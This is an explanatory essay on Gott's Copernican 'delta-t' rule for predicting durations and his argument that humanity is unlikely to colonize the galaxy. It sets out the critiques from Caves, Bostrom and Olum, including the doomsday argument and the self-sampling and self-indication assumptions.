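# Gott's Copernican argument that humanity will not colonize the galaxy

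## How does Gott predict how long something will last?

Gott's Copernican argument tries to estimate the future of the human species from the premise that you, the person considering the question, are a random intelligent observer. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published it in *Nature* on May 27, 1993. From this premise he derived a range for how long humanity will last, and he concluded that we are unlikely to colonize the galaxy. The argument relies on a method for predicting how long a thing will last from its present age alone. Gott calls this method the delta-t argument, after physicists' shorthand for an interval of time. Physicists and philosophers have argued over it ever since.

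The Copernican principle is the working assumption that your location is not special. It is named after Nicolaus Copernicus, who in the 16th century displaced the Earth from the center of the universe. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, an article for *New Scientist*, gives a later example. Edwin Hubble observed about the same number of galaxies receding from us in every direction, which made our own galaxy look like the center of a great explosion. Scientists concluded that the universe must look that way from every galaxy. Gott says the principle works because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so any given observer is more likely to be in an ordinary one. He thinks the same holds for time, so the moment at which you happen to observe something is probably not special in its history.

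### From the Berlin Wall to a general rule

Gott had the idea in the summer of 1969, on holiday in Europe after graduating from Harvard. He visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and wondered how long it would stand. He knew little about East-West relations, but he had not come to see the Wall go up or come down, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random moment of its existence. There was then a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. If he was at the start of that half, one quarter of the Wall's life had passed and three quarters remained, so its future would be three times as long as its past. If he was at the end, its future would be one third as long as its past. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting more than two and two-thirds years but less than 24. It came down in November 1989, twenty years later.

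The general version takes a few lines of algebra. The past is the time a thing has already lasted, the future is the time it has left, and the total is their sum.

1. If you observe the thing at a random moment, the fraction of the total that is already past is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The chance that this fraction is at most one tenth is therefore one tenth, the chance that it is at most one quarter is one quarter, and so on.
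2. Suppose the future is at least Y times as long as the past. Then the total is at least (1 + Y) times the past, which means that the past makes up at most 1/(1 + Y) of the total.
3. By step 1, the chance of that is 1/(1 + Y).

Under Gott's rule, **the chance that something's future is at least Y times as long as its past is 1/(1 + Y)**. When Y = 1, this means that anything you come across has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The chance that its future is at least a third as long as its past is 3/4, and the chance that it is at least three times as long is 1/4. The chance that it falls between those two lengths is therefore 1/2, which gives the 50% interval Gott used at the Berlin Wall.

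For the *Nature* paper, Gott wanted the 95% confidence level that scientists more often require. The chance that the future is more than 39 times as long as the past is 1/40, or 2.5%, and the chance that it is less than 1/39 as long is also 2.5%. There is therefore a 95% chance that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so Gott's rule gives a 95% chance that the species will last at least another 5,100 years but less than another 7.8 million. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) compares this with the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals 300,000, and the average mammal species about 2 million. If you ignore our age as an intelligent species and treat us as a typical mammal, you get a future of 50,000 to 7.4 million years. Gott calls the similarity sobering,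 since his own estimate uses no biology. The upper limits nearly coincide, but the lower limits differ by a factor of ten.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Most of the dispute over Gott's rule uses the vocabulary of Bayes's theorem, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Gott explains it with two urns, adapting an example from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn without knowing which it is. Your *prior*, the probability you give each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, is one half for each urn. You then draw a ball at random, and it is number 7. The *likelihood*, the probability of drawing that ball if a given hypothesis is true, is 1/10 for the small urn and 1/1,000 for the large one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives the relative sizes of the *posteriors*,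 the probabilities after the evidence. The small urn is now 100 times as probable as the large one.

In Gott's reasoning, a thing's present age is like the number on the ball. If the thing will last a very long time, you could have come across it at many different moments, so you are less likely to have done so at any particular early one. Finding it young is therefore evidence that its total life is short.

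The strength of your conclusion also depends on the prior. Suppose someone had chosen your urn from a warehouse where only one urn in a thousand was small. Ball 7 would still count 100 to 1 in favor of the small urn, but the posterior would favor the large one by about ten to one. The philosophers Monton and Kierland point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that the delta-t argument can't take such knowledge into account, so everyone who agrees about a thing's age must make the same prediction. Gott later derived his rule from a particular prior, but some of his critics reject that derivation.

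### How the predictions turned out

On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, Gott used *The New Yorker* to list all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays and musicals then open. He telephoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been running, and then noted when each one closed. He could not choose convenient cases, because the publication date fixed the moment of observation and he included every show on the list.

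By the time of his 2007 paper, 40 of the 44 shows had closed, all within the 95% limits. *Marisol*, seven days old on the date of the test, closed after another 10 days. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for 765 more, close to its upper limit of 936. *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. A news article quoted in *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017), a discussion thread on the website MetaFilter, reported that 42 had closed and two were still open as of 2016, again without a miss. A correct 95% interval should miss about two times in 42, so the predictions did slightly better than expected. That could easily be luck, because if the shows were independent of one another, there would be no misses about one time in nine.

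The larger test covered the 313 heads of state and heads of government who held power on the same day. In 2007 Gott reported that the 95% interval had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided, assuming that none of those still in office would stay there past the age of 100. This test is the better evidence of the two because its success rate, 94.55% of the decided cases, is close to the predicted 95%.

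### Why success may be cheap

The physicist Carlton Caves read about these results in *The New Yorker* in 1999 and was astonished. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, does not dispute the scores, but argues that the intervals are so wide that it is easy to be right. For example, *Nature* had been publishing for 123 years in 1993, and Gott gave it a 95% chance of lasting between 3.15 and 4,800 more years, a range anyone could have written down without analysis.

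Caves prefers to judge the rule by the odds it gives to long survival. For *Nature*, it implies an even chance of at least another 123 years, a one in five chance of another 492, and a one in twenty chance of another 2,337. Caves remarks that accepting these figures takes a great deal of faith in human institutions. He compares them with a simple model in which an established journal runs a constant risk of closing and lasts another 60 years on average. The chance of another 123 years then falls to about 13%, and the chance of another 492 to about 3 in 10,000. He offers the model only to show that a plausible assumption about how long journals survive changes the odds a lot, while the 95% interval would have counted as a success either way.

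In 1996 the science writer James Glanz asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again. Glanz (2000) recalls in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* that Gott gave a 95% chance that they would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if the team still existed then. They won in 2005, and Gott counts this as a success. Caves calculated in a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), that the rule had given only a 10% chance of a win by 2005. Treating all 30 clubs as equally good gives a 26% chance.

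Gott's published scores do not settle this complaint because they are all for the 95% interval. For instance, he does not report how many of the 313 leaders served longer after May 27, 1993 than before it. Under his rule, about half should have.

Caves also looked for a way to test the long odds within a few years, and chose dogs. In December 1999 he drew up a notarized list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves picked the six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live that long, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor. If the rule was right for those dogs, Gott could expect to come out $3,000 ahead, with about an 11% chance of losing money.

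Gott turned the offer down. "I don't do bets," he told Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), adding that the bet was biased and that his theory works for a dog picked at random from the list. He also wrote that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He expected the 95% interval to hold for at least 22 of all 24 dogs. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any prospect of living more than 39 times as long again. All six old dogs had died by the middle of 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

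Gott and Caves both seem to be right about the dogs. In a group chosen without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. Caves agrees that Gott's rule describes such a group, but he thinks this is trivial. Telling a baseball crowd that half of them are in the first half of their lives would surprise no one, but a 60-year-old in that crowd would object if told he had an even chance of reaching 120. Gott's best-known predictions are like the one about the 60-year-old, because the Wall, *Nature* and the human species are each a single thing whose age he knew.

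### Where the rule fails, and what Gott says about it

Caves gives three cases in which following the rule would be foolish.

- **The gas timer.** Terrorists lock you in a small room. They tell you that at some time in the next 24 hours they will start a timer, and that after 30 minutes poison gas will fill the room. They drug you, and you wake to find the timer reading 20 minutes. By Gott's rule there is a two-thirds chance that you have 10 minutes or more to live, and the 95% interval stretches to 13 hours. In fact you have exactly 10 minutes.
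- **The birthday party.** Looking for your book club, you knock at the wrong house and find a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. The rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and one chance in three of living past 150.
- **The excited atom.** An atom has been in an excited state for 15 minutes, and you know that such atoms last 20 minutes on average. The rule gives it one chance in five of lasting another hour. The true figure is about one in twenty, and it would be the same whatever the atom's age, because atoms of this kind do not grow old.

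In each of these cases you know something about how long such things last, and the rule ignores it. Caves took Gott to be offering a rule for any phenomenon, whatever else you know about it. Monton and Kierland think this reading is uncharitable, and Gott's writing gives them a good deal of support. Gott agreed that a known decay rate makes an atom's age irrelevant. In the *New Scientist* article he also warned against using the formula at a friend's wedding, because you are there to see the marriage begin. You could use it on a marriage you happen to think about on an ordinary day.

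He also concedes that actuarial data, meaning records of how long comparable things have lasted, can give a narrower range where they exist. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper came out, and the rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the past rates of re-election, death and resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper came out. Gott compares the first estimate to a telescope that locates an X-ray source within a large patch of sky. A better telescope may later narrow the patch, but the first location will still have been right.

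So Gott proposes the rule for cases of near-ignorance. Monton and Kierland defend this use by imagining a visitor to a geyser park who has no idea how long geysers erupt. According to the signs, one geyser has been erupting for minutes and another for years. Most people would be more surprised to see the second one stop in front of them, so a geyser's present age does seem to give the visitor some evidence of how much longer it will erupt. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that someone without data should collect some. Monton and Kierland answer that data are sometimes hard to get, and that a person may still make an estimate in the meantime.

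Gott puts the human species in this class. We know of no other intelligent species, so we have no lifetimes to compare with ours, and he argues that the Copernican estimate may be the best available. Caves doubts that we are so ignorant. A species survives by adapting to changes in its surroundings, and technology may be speeding up those changes or giving us new ways to survive them. Caves thinks a universal statistical rule is the wrong way to answer such a question. Gott also consults the record of mammal species, but no mammal in that record had the means to leave the Earth, so it doesn't show how long a species with that ability lasts.

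## Why does Gott conclude that we will not colonize the galaxy?

Gott bases his conclusion on how many people will ever live, rather than on how long our species will last. A colonized galaxy would hold so many people that almost everyone who ever lived would live in the colonies. You live on Earth, so Gott infers that colonization is unlikely. His range for the future of our species, 5,100 to 7.8 million years, does not rule it out. Estimates of how long it would take to settle the whole galaxy with slow ships run from about 5 million to 50 million years, so a species near the top of his range might just have time.

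### Counting births

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993, *Nature*) applies the Copernican principle to who you are as well as to when you observe something. Gott treats you as a random draw from all intelligent observers, past, present and future. He defines an intelligent observer as a member of a species that can reason abstractly and ask questions such as how long it will last.

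The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this wording in *Anthropic Principles*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). He thinks it is closer to the right idea than the other formulations he examines, but he has two quibbles. Gott writes that your location was "picked at random", as if God had placed each soul in the cosmos by chance. Gott also assumes that you could have been any of the other observers, which is debatable. Bostrom considers both quibbles minor, because you can reason as if you were randomly selected without believing that any such selection took place.

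If every observer counts equally, centuries with more people count for more. In a later chapter, *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom therefore restates Gott's rule using a "population clock" that advances one unit with each human birth. About 60 billion humans have been born so far, so the rule gives a 95% chance that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more will be born.

How many years this allows depends on the size of the population. Bostrom supposes that it levels off at 12 billion and that people live for 80 years, which makes 150 million births a year. There is then a 75% chance that humanity ends within 1,200 years. At the same rate, humanity would reach the upper limit of 2.3 trillion births in about 15,600 years, 500 times sooner than the 7.8 million years that Gott calculates from how long humanity has existed. Humanity could still last for millions of years if the population fell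 sharply or people lived much longer, but filling the galaxy with people would take far more than 2.3 trillion births.

### The first billionth of all humans

In the *New Scientist* article, Gott puts our chance of colonizing the entire galaxy at about one in a billion. He assumes that colonization would multiply the present population by about a billion, the equivalent of filling a billion planets as crowded as the Earth. You would then be among the first billionth of all humans. Under his rule, the chance that future births will outnumber past ones by at least a billion to one is 1/(1 + 1,000,000,000), or about one in a billion.

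Gott reasons the same way about the musical *Cats*, which was advertised as "Now and Forever". If the show had run forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would live more than a trillion years from now, so anyone who saw it in 1993 would be in an implausibly special position.

Gott's step from population to births has a gap. His factor of a billion refers to people alive at one time, while "all humans" means everyone ever born, so the answer depends on how long the colonized galaxy lasts. About 6 billion people were alive when he wrote, a tenth of everyone born by then. Suppose that a billion times as many people fill the galaxy and live for 80 years each.

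- If the galaxy stays full for one lifetime, it adds 100 million times as many births as there have been so far. The chance under Gott's rule is one in 100 million.
- If it stays full for ten lifetimes, or 800 years, the chance is one in a billion.
- If it stays full for a million years, the chance is less than one in a trillion.

Gott's figure is probably too high by his own rule, because settling the galaxy would itself take millions of years. It would be too low if the colonists spread out thinly or lived for a very long time, because there would be fewer births. Bostrom's main objection is that the figure leaves out everything else we know about our chances.

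Gott expects some people to reply that we live in a special century, because space travel, genetic engineering and computers might lead to new intelligent species, including machines, that could survive for a billion years. He answers that nearly all the observers in such a lineage would live after the breakthrough, so you should ask yourself, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" He thinks the present seems so eventful because you are likely to be born when the population is high, and more people make more discoveries.

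### Comparing species

In a second argument, Gott compares intelligent species with one another. He says that the fraction of civilizations that colonize their galaxies is probably small, because otherwise you would probably be living in one that had.

The reasoning is easy to put into algebra. Suppose that a fraction f of intelligent species colonize their galaxies, and that each of these has K times as many observers as a species that stays at home. The share of all observers who belong to the species that stay at home is then

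(1 − f) / (1 − f + fK).

Suppose a fraction f of intelligent species colonize their galaxies, and each of these has on average K times as many observers as a species that does not. At least half of all observers belong to non-colonizing species only if f is no greater than 1/(1 + K). If K is a billion, this requires that no more than about one species in a billion colonize. If one in a million did, 99.9% of all observers would belong to colonizing species.

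The limit is inexact because the share doesn't have to be a half. If you accept being in a minority of 5%, f could be as high as 19 in a billion, which is still tiny.

You know only that you live on your home planet, as the ancestors of any colonists once did, so you also don't know that your species will stay there. Suppose colonizing species had about as many members before they left as other species ever have. Then of all the observers who live before any colonization by their species, a fraction f belong to species that will later colonize. If you are a random member of that group, the chance that humanity will colonize the galaxy is also f.

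This argument depends on the existence of other intelligent species, and we have not found any. Olum (2004), in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, uses the same reasoning to argue that we should expect to find ourselves in a huge civilization. We don't, and Olum takes this as a sign that something is wrong, possibly with the reasoning itself.

### Where are the extraterrestrials?

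Gott uses the argument to predict what astronomers will find. *Already, Now, We Are Forgotten on Those Stellar Shores* (Corliss, 1993) quotes his conclusion that we should not expect to see in our galaxy a Dyson sphere civilization, one that surrounds its star with structures that capture most of the star's light. Gott also does not expect a Kardashev type III civilization, which uses the energy of a whole galaxy, anywhere within the range of present observation. Civilizations on that scale could support enormous populations, so if they were common, you would probably be in one.

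Gott uses similar reasoning to answer the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked why we see no sign of extraterrestrials if the galaxy is so old and large. *Odds on the Human Future* (2007), an article on the interstellar travel website Centauri Dreams, quotes his reply that "a significant fraction must be sitting on their home planets", since that is where we are. This doesn't fully answer Fermi, because a single species that colonized our galaxy could have reached us even if all the others stayed at home. The limit on f addresses this possibility. If only one species in a billion colonizes, even a galaxy with a million intelligent species would have only about one chance in a thousand of producing a colonizer.

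Gott writes that the odds are against us because "living things usually do not live up to their maximum potential," not because we lack the ability. Intelligence gives us vast potential, but to fulfil it we would have to do something that most intelligent species do not. The counting argument can't confirm this explanation, because it would give the same odds whether species lost interest in space or destroyed themselves.

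Gott's historical example is China, which sent fleets as far as Africa under Admiral Cheng Ho in the 15th century and then gave up exploring. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a planet has many cultures and only one needs to be expansionist at the right time. Europe carried on exploring when China stopped. The objection weakens the example, but Gott's odds do not depend on the example.

### Born on planet number 1

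In his 2007 paper, Gott asks how many planets humans will ever be born on, and gets a more hopeful answer. He starts from a puzzle in Harold Jeffreys's *Theory of Probability* (1939). A traveler arrives in an unfamiliar town, where the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, and sees tram number 100. How many trams does the town have?

1. Jeffreys gives each possible total n a prior proportional to 1/n, to express ignorance of even the rough size of the number.
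2. If there are n trams, the likelihood of seeing number 100 is 1/n, or zero if n is less than 100.
3. The posterior is therefore proportional to 1/n², for totals of 100 or more.
4. Integrating this gives a chance of 100/N that there are at least N trams. There is an even chance of 200 or more, and one chance in ten of 1,000 or more.

You were born on planet number 1 of all the planets on which humans will ever be born. Gott compares this to boarding a tram in your hometown and finding that it is tram number 1. The chance that humans will be born on at least N planets, counting Earth, is then 1/N. This gives a 50% chance that we will settle a second planet, a 10% chance of reaching at least ten planets, and a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a billion.

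The 50% is too high if you count in whole planets. Gott's formula treats n as a continuous quantity, which makes little difference for tram 100 but a large difference for tram 1. Summing 1/n² over all whole numbers from n = 1 gives π²/6, about 1.645. The n = 1 term, in which we only ever live on Earth, contributes 1 of that, so the chance that we never settle another planet is about 61%, and the chance that we do is about 39%. For large N, the chance of reaching N planets is about 0.61/N, so the outlook for colonizing the galaxy hardly changes.

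Another weakness is that, unlike the trams in the puzzle, some planets may be much more likely to be yours than others. The Earth has already had 60 billion births. If every other human settlement stayed small, you would almost certainly be born on the Earth however many settlements there were, so you could infer little about their number from being born here. The argument from births avoids this difficulty because it counts people directly.

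### Why Gott wants a colony on Mars

Gott thinks we should try to settle Mars soon, because our ability to travel in space may not last long. Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, and by his rule it had a 95% chance of lasting at least another 10 months but less than another 1,248 years. The 1,248 years include only years in which people fly in space, so they could be spread over a longer period with gaps. By 2006 human spaceflight was 45 years old, and by the same rule it had an even chance of ending within another 45 years.

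In 1993, the rule gave the spaceflight program an even chance of lasting until 2025, which it did. This is only weak evidence about the rule, because the rule gave the opposite result the same probability.

These periods are short compared with the 200,000-year history of our species. If spaceflight ends before we settle anywhere else, we could be stranded on Earth for the rest of our existence. In an interview with PBS, Gott recalled people in the 1960s suggesting that we wait to go to the Moon until the 1990s, when it would be easier. By the 1990s it was harder, because governments were willing to spend less. He says the real space race is to found a colony before we foolishly give up going into space.

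Gott wants the Mars colony to support itself so that it can survive if Earth stops funding it. His plan starts with eight people who would stay on Mars and have children, with frozen eggs and sperm for genetic diversity. He estimates that they would need 501 tons of equipment and supplies on Mars. NASA had put about 10,500 tons into low Earth orbit over the previous 45 years, and by his calculation an equal effort could land 2,146 tons on Mars. He estimates that radiation might shorten the colonists' lives by about six years even if they lived ten meters underground. With four children per couple, eight people could become 8,000 in 300 years and 8 million in 600.

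Such a colony is compatible with Gott's odds against our filling the galaxy. At that rate of growth, Mars would have had about 17 million births after 600 years, less than 0.03% of the number Earth has already had. A colony that small would not make you unusually early in human history.

The advice is harder to reconcile with a rule that considers only age, since the forecast is the same whether or not a species builds rockets. Monton, whom Centauri Dreams also quotes, supports the plan and says we shouldn't be fatalistic about Copernican predictions, because we can act to improve our chances. This is consistent with the rule if the rule gives only a first estimate, since a thriving colony would be new evidence and justify a new forecast. But the journalist John Tierney suggests that the typical civilization may reach our stage, work out that it will probably die unless it colonizes other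 planets, and then die anyway.

Gott calls a colony a life insurance policy and estimates that even one might as much as double our long-term survival prospects. This would be true only if the two planets faced largely separate dangers. Another reader of Centauri Dreams argued that a colony might save us from an asteroid, but that if our tendency to destroy ourselves is innate, the colonists would take it with them. The reader would rather spend the money on biotechnology and on finding and destroying dangerous asteroids. Gott's rule can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't account for what causes a species to go extinct.

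Gott also says that colonies can found other colonies, which is hard to reconcile with his odds for the galaxy. Under the 1/N formula, if we reach any given number of planets, we have only an even chance of ever reaching twice as many. It takes about 30 doublings to get from one planet to a billion, so colonizing the galaxy is as unlikely as getting 30 heads in a row. But if each new colony makes humanity safer and can send out settlers, the later doublings should be easier than the first.

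## Does your early birth really make colonization a billion times less likely?

Gott's one-in-a-billion figure is based only on your place in the order of human births. His critics say it leaves out how likely colonization was to begin with. Some add that your existence is also evidence, and that it makes colonization more likely.

Suppose humanity has only two possible futures. In *stay*, we never settle the galaxy, and 100 billion humans are born in total. In *colonize*, we fill the galaxy, and the total is a billion times larger. Before considering when you were born, you think the two futures are equally likely. Your *birth rank*, your place in the order of all human births, is about 60 billion, which is possible in either future.

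### Putting the prior back

If you are a random draw from all humans, your chance of having your particular birth rank is one in 100 billion under *stay* and a billion times smaller under *colonize*. Your birth rank therefore favors *stay* by a billion to one. If the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are also a billion to one, which matches Gott's figure.

The match depends on the even prior. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom objects that Gott leaves out the prior. If you belonged to a terrorist group that was going to blow up Stonehenge tonight, he argues, you would be foolish to forecast its future from its age of nearly 4,000 years. Gott reserves his rule for cases where we know almost nothing, but Bostrom says we know too much about humanity for the rule to apply.

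John Leslie's version, the doomsday argument, includes the prior. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and Leslie set it out in print in 1989. Bostrom illustrates it with two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. If you first give the smaller total a 5% chance, your birth rank raises that to about 98%. Leslie concludes that the risk of early extinction is greater than we thought, though not that we are doomed, and that we should work harder to reduce it.

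In the example, suppose you start out 99.9% sure that we will colonize the galaxy. Your birth rank reduces that probability to about one in a million. To end up at even odds, you would have to start at a billion to one in favor. The result does depend on the prior, but few people have a prior strong enough for colonization to remain likely.

Bostrom calls the principle behind this calculation the *self-sampling assumption*, or SSA. Under SSA, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the actual observers, past, present, and future, in some group. Here the group is all humans, although philosophers disagree about which group to use.

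### Why a thing's age may tell you little

Caves argues that Gott also overlooked some evidence. Suppose equal numbers of short and long shows open every day in a large city. The short ones run for 10 days and the long ones for 1,000. You walk past a theater and see that a show is on.

1. Before you saw that it was running, the odds between short and long were even.
2. A long show runs for 100 times as many days, so on any given day 100 times as many long shows are running. The odds are now 100 to 1 that this one is long.
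3. A poster says the show opened a week ago. One in ten of the short shows now running is that old, but only one in 1,000 of the long ones. This favors a short show by 100 to 1.
4. The two factors cancel, and the odds are even again.

You can check this by considering only the shows that opened a week ago. Half have short runs and half have long runs, and all of them are still running.

The same holds for any prior w(T) over the total duration T. Finding the thing in progress multiplies the prior by T, and learning its age multiplies it by 1/T. The two factors cancel, which leaves the original prior with durations shorter than the present age ruled out. Caves says that if Gott had not known when the Berlin Wall went up, he could reasonably have assumed an even chance of being in the middle half of its life. But Gott knew the wall was eight years old, so he should have used his prior expectations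 about how long such a wall would last, leaving out lifetimes of less than eight years.

This analysis still gives Gott's rule, but only if w(T) is proportional to 1/T². The chance of lasting at least a time t is then proportional to 1/t, so something that has already reached age t has a 1/(1 + Y) chance of reaching (1 + Y)t. Caves accepts this prior when you can't identify any time scale for the thing you're studying, and then calls Gott's rule "your best bet". He thinks such cases are uncommon. A Broadway show, for example, has identifiable time scales because it has to survive its first reviews and later a change in public taste.

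Some real durations have a distribution close to 1/T². *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2002) examined Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Beyond a peak at 50 to 100 days, the distribution of running times fell off roughly as 1/T^1.7, which helps explain why Gott did well with established shows. His rule does worse with new ones. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but in Olum's data only 78% of such shows did.

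Olum doubts that any smooth curve of this kind fits humanity. He thinks we may destroy ourselves fairly soon, but if we don't, we will probably colonize the galaxy and last a very long time, so a sensible prior would have two peaks. He adds that how long we took to develop dangerous technology hardly affects whether we will survive it.

### Trams in your hometown

P. Buch objected to the missing factor of T before Caves did, in a 1994 letter to *Nature* in which he also objected to the missing prior. Gott replied with the prior from the tram puzzle, proportional to 1/T, which statisticians call the *Jeffreys prior*. Combined with a likelihood of 1/T, this prior gives Gott's rule, as it did with the trams. Caves calls this derivation "dead wrong". The likelihood of 1/T holds only for things already in progress, so he says the prior needs the extra factor of T that comes from knowing that they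 are in progress.

Gott answered in 2007 by setting the tram puzzle in your hometown. More people come from large towns than from small ones, so your hometown is probably larger than a town picked at random. He accepts that this cancels the likelihood if you know the distribution of town sizes, such as an exponential distribution with a known rate λ, where the average town has 1/λ trams. But if you don't know λ, Gott gives it a Jeffreys prior, and the prior for your hometown is again 1/n.

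Whether he is right depends on how you do the weighting. The integrals below run over all positive values of λ.

- **A random town.** For a given λ, the probability density for n trams is λe^(−λn). Averaging over λ with the prior 1/λ gives ∫ e^(−λn) dλ = 1/n.
- **Your hometown, weighting by size within each λ.** The density becomes λ²n e^(−λn), where the extra λ keeps the total probability at 1. The average is ∫ λn e^(−λn) dλ = 1/n, as Gott says.
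- **Your hometown, weighting across values of λ as well.** Towns are larger when λ is small, so you also multiply by the average size, 1/λ. The average is now ∫ n e^(−λn) dλ = 1, so the prior is flat.

If the prior is flat, seeing tram number 100 makes the posterior probability of a total of n trams proportional to 1/n, for n of 100 or more. This posterior is the prior for a random town with totals below 100 removed, as Caves's analysis requires. The total needs an upper limit, because otherwise the probabilities add up to infinity. If no town can have more than a million trams, the chance of at least 1,000 is 75%, compared with about 10% by Gott's method.

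So the disagreement is about whether living in a town is evidence that towns are large. The Berlin Wall is an easier case. Gott could have gone to Berlin when there was no wall, so finding it there was some evidence that such walls last. He could still say that the Jeffreys prior describes his ignorance after finding the Wall in place. Caves notes that this amounts to starting with a prior of 1/T².

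Olum doubts that anyone is as ignorant as the Jeffreys prior implies. Gott had suggested cutting off that prior at 10^5,000,000 years. With that limit, it would have given a newly built Berlin Wall only about one chance in a million of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

Gott also argues that the Jeffreys prior must be correct because it agrees with a poll of all observers. Half of all passengers are on trams in the first half of their town's numbers. But that poll includes passengers on trams of every number, and the fraction can be different for passengers on tram 100. If no town has more than 150 trams, none of them are in the first half, because their town would need at least 200 trams.

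Monton and Kierland defend Gott with an example of two geysers, but it doesn't settle whether his formula is right. Suppose that one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and the other for ten years. Gott's 95% range for how much longer they will erupt is about 15 seconds to 6.5 hours for the first, and three months to 390 years for the second. Caves's method can also give the second a longer future, because ten years of erupting rules out many more short durations than ten minutes does.

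### Nobody observes humanity from outside

You could not have looked for humanity and found that it was already over, as you could with a show or a wall. It is therefore unclear whether finding that humanity still exists should count in favor of a long duration.

Bostrom says that Gott's method requires the period in which you might have made your observation to be longer if the thing you observe lasts longer, and shorter if it doesn't. The Berlin Wall doesn't meet this requirement, but your own species may, if you could only have been human.

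That condition matters because there may be other intelligent species. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of his book, Bostrom sets out a *no-outsider requirement*, which says that when you apply SSA, you must not leave out observers who belong in the group. His example is a universe with a million small civilizations and a million large ones. With the numbers used here, the small ones stay at home and have 100 billion members each, while the large ones colonize and have a billion times as many. You know all this, but you don't know which kind humanity is.

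Almost all observers belong to colonizing species, so being a member of some species favors *colonize* by a billion to one. Being among the first 100 billion members of your species counts against *colonize* by the same factor, because this is true of everyone in a species that stays but of only one in a billion members of a species that colonizes. The two factors cancel, and the odds return to the prior. Bostrom credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with first making this point, in 1992.

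The cancellation works because you know that half of all species colonize. In reality we have no idea what the fraction is. Bostrom says your early position would then be a reason to think colonizing species are rarer than you had supposed. This is close to Gott's argument from comparing species.

Olum finds it strange that our prospects should depend on aliens too far away ever to affect us. Bostrom replies that the aliens affect only what it is reasonable for us to believe, not what will happen to us.

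### Does existing count as evidence?

Dieks, Olum and others get the same cancellation without any aliens. They use what Bostrom calls the *self-indication assumption*, or SIA, which is that your existence favors a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers that would exist if it were true. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) showed in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* that this exactly cancels the doomsday argument. The table gives the odds of *colonize* to *stay* at each step of the example.

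| | Before considering that you exist | After considering that you exist | After learning your birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA without SIA | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 billion |
| SSA with SIA | 1 to 1 | 1 billion to 1 | 1 to 1 |

SIA makes a world more probable the more people live in it, just as weighting across values of λ did with trams. If you accept SIA, your early birth doesn't change the odds that humanity will colonize the galaxy.

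Olum defends SIA with a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom had also discussed. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. By Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning, heads is 99% likely, since only 1% of the people created on tails would be in those rooms. Olum says the chance of heads is one half.

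Olum compares two ways of running the experiment with volunteers. If the experimenter chooses all the subjects at random from a large pool, being chosen is evidence for tails, and a low room number brings you back to even odds. If she instead guarantees you a place whichever way the coin lands, a low room number favors heads. Olum thinks God's coin toss is like the random selection, because a guarantee would make you special. At most ten of the 1,000 people created on tails could have been guaranteed a place on heads.

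He also points out that under Leslie and Bostrom's opposing view, the chance of heads jumps suddenly. Suppose tails creates ten billion people. If heads creates nobody, you can be certain of tails, because you exist. If heads creates just one person, their reasoning puts the chance of heads at one half before you look at your room number. Under SIA, that chance is about one in ten billion, and it rises gradually as heads creates more people.

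Olum also imagines a gambler who plans to spend her winnings on space colonies, which would greatly increase the number of people who ever live. By the doomsday argument, she should think fair dice are less likely than usual to fall in her favor. Olum extends this to a nearby star that has a 90% chance of exploding as a supernova. If we firmly commit to colonizing space should it explode, the same reasoning makes the explosion improbable, even if any explosion would already have happened. Olum calls this ridiculous and rejects the reasoning behind it. Bostrom says such results are less bad than they look.

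### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA has an awkward consequence of its own, which Bostrom illustrates with a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. Both describe a finite universe, but one predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. The physicists are about to run a simple test to decide between them when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely.

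In the doomsday case, learning your birth rank cancels the effect of SIA. The philosopher doesn't know his rank among all observers in the universe, so nothing cancels the effect in his case. Bostrom adds that SIA would make you certain that the universe is infinite, provided you had already given that some chance. He thinks whether the universe is infinite should be a question for science, and he rejects SIA.

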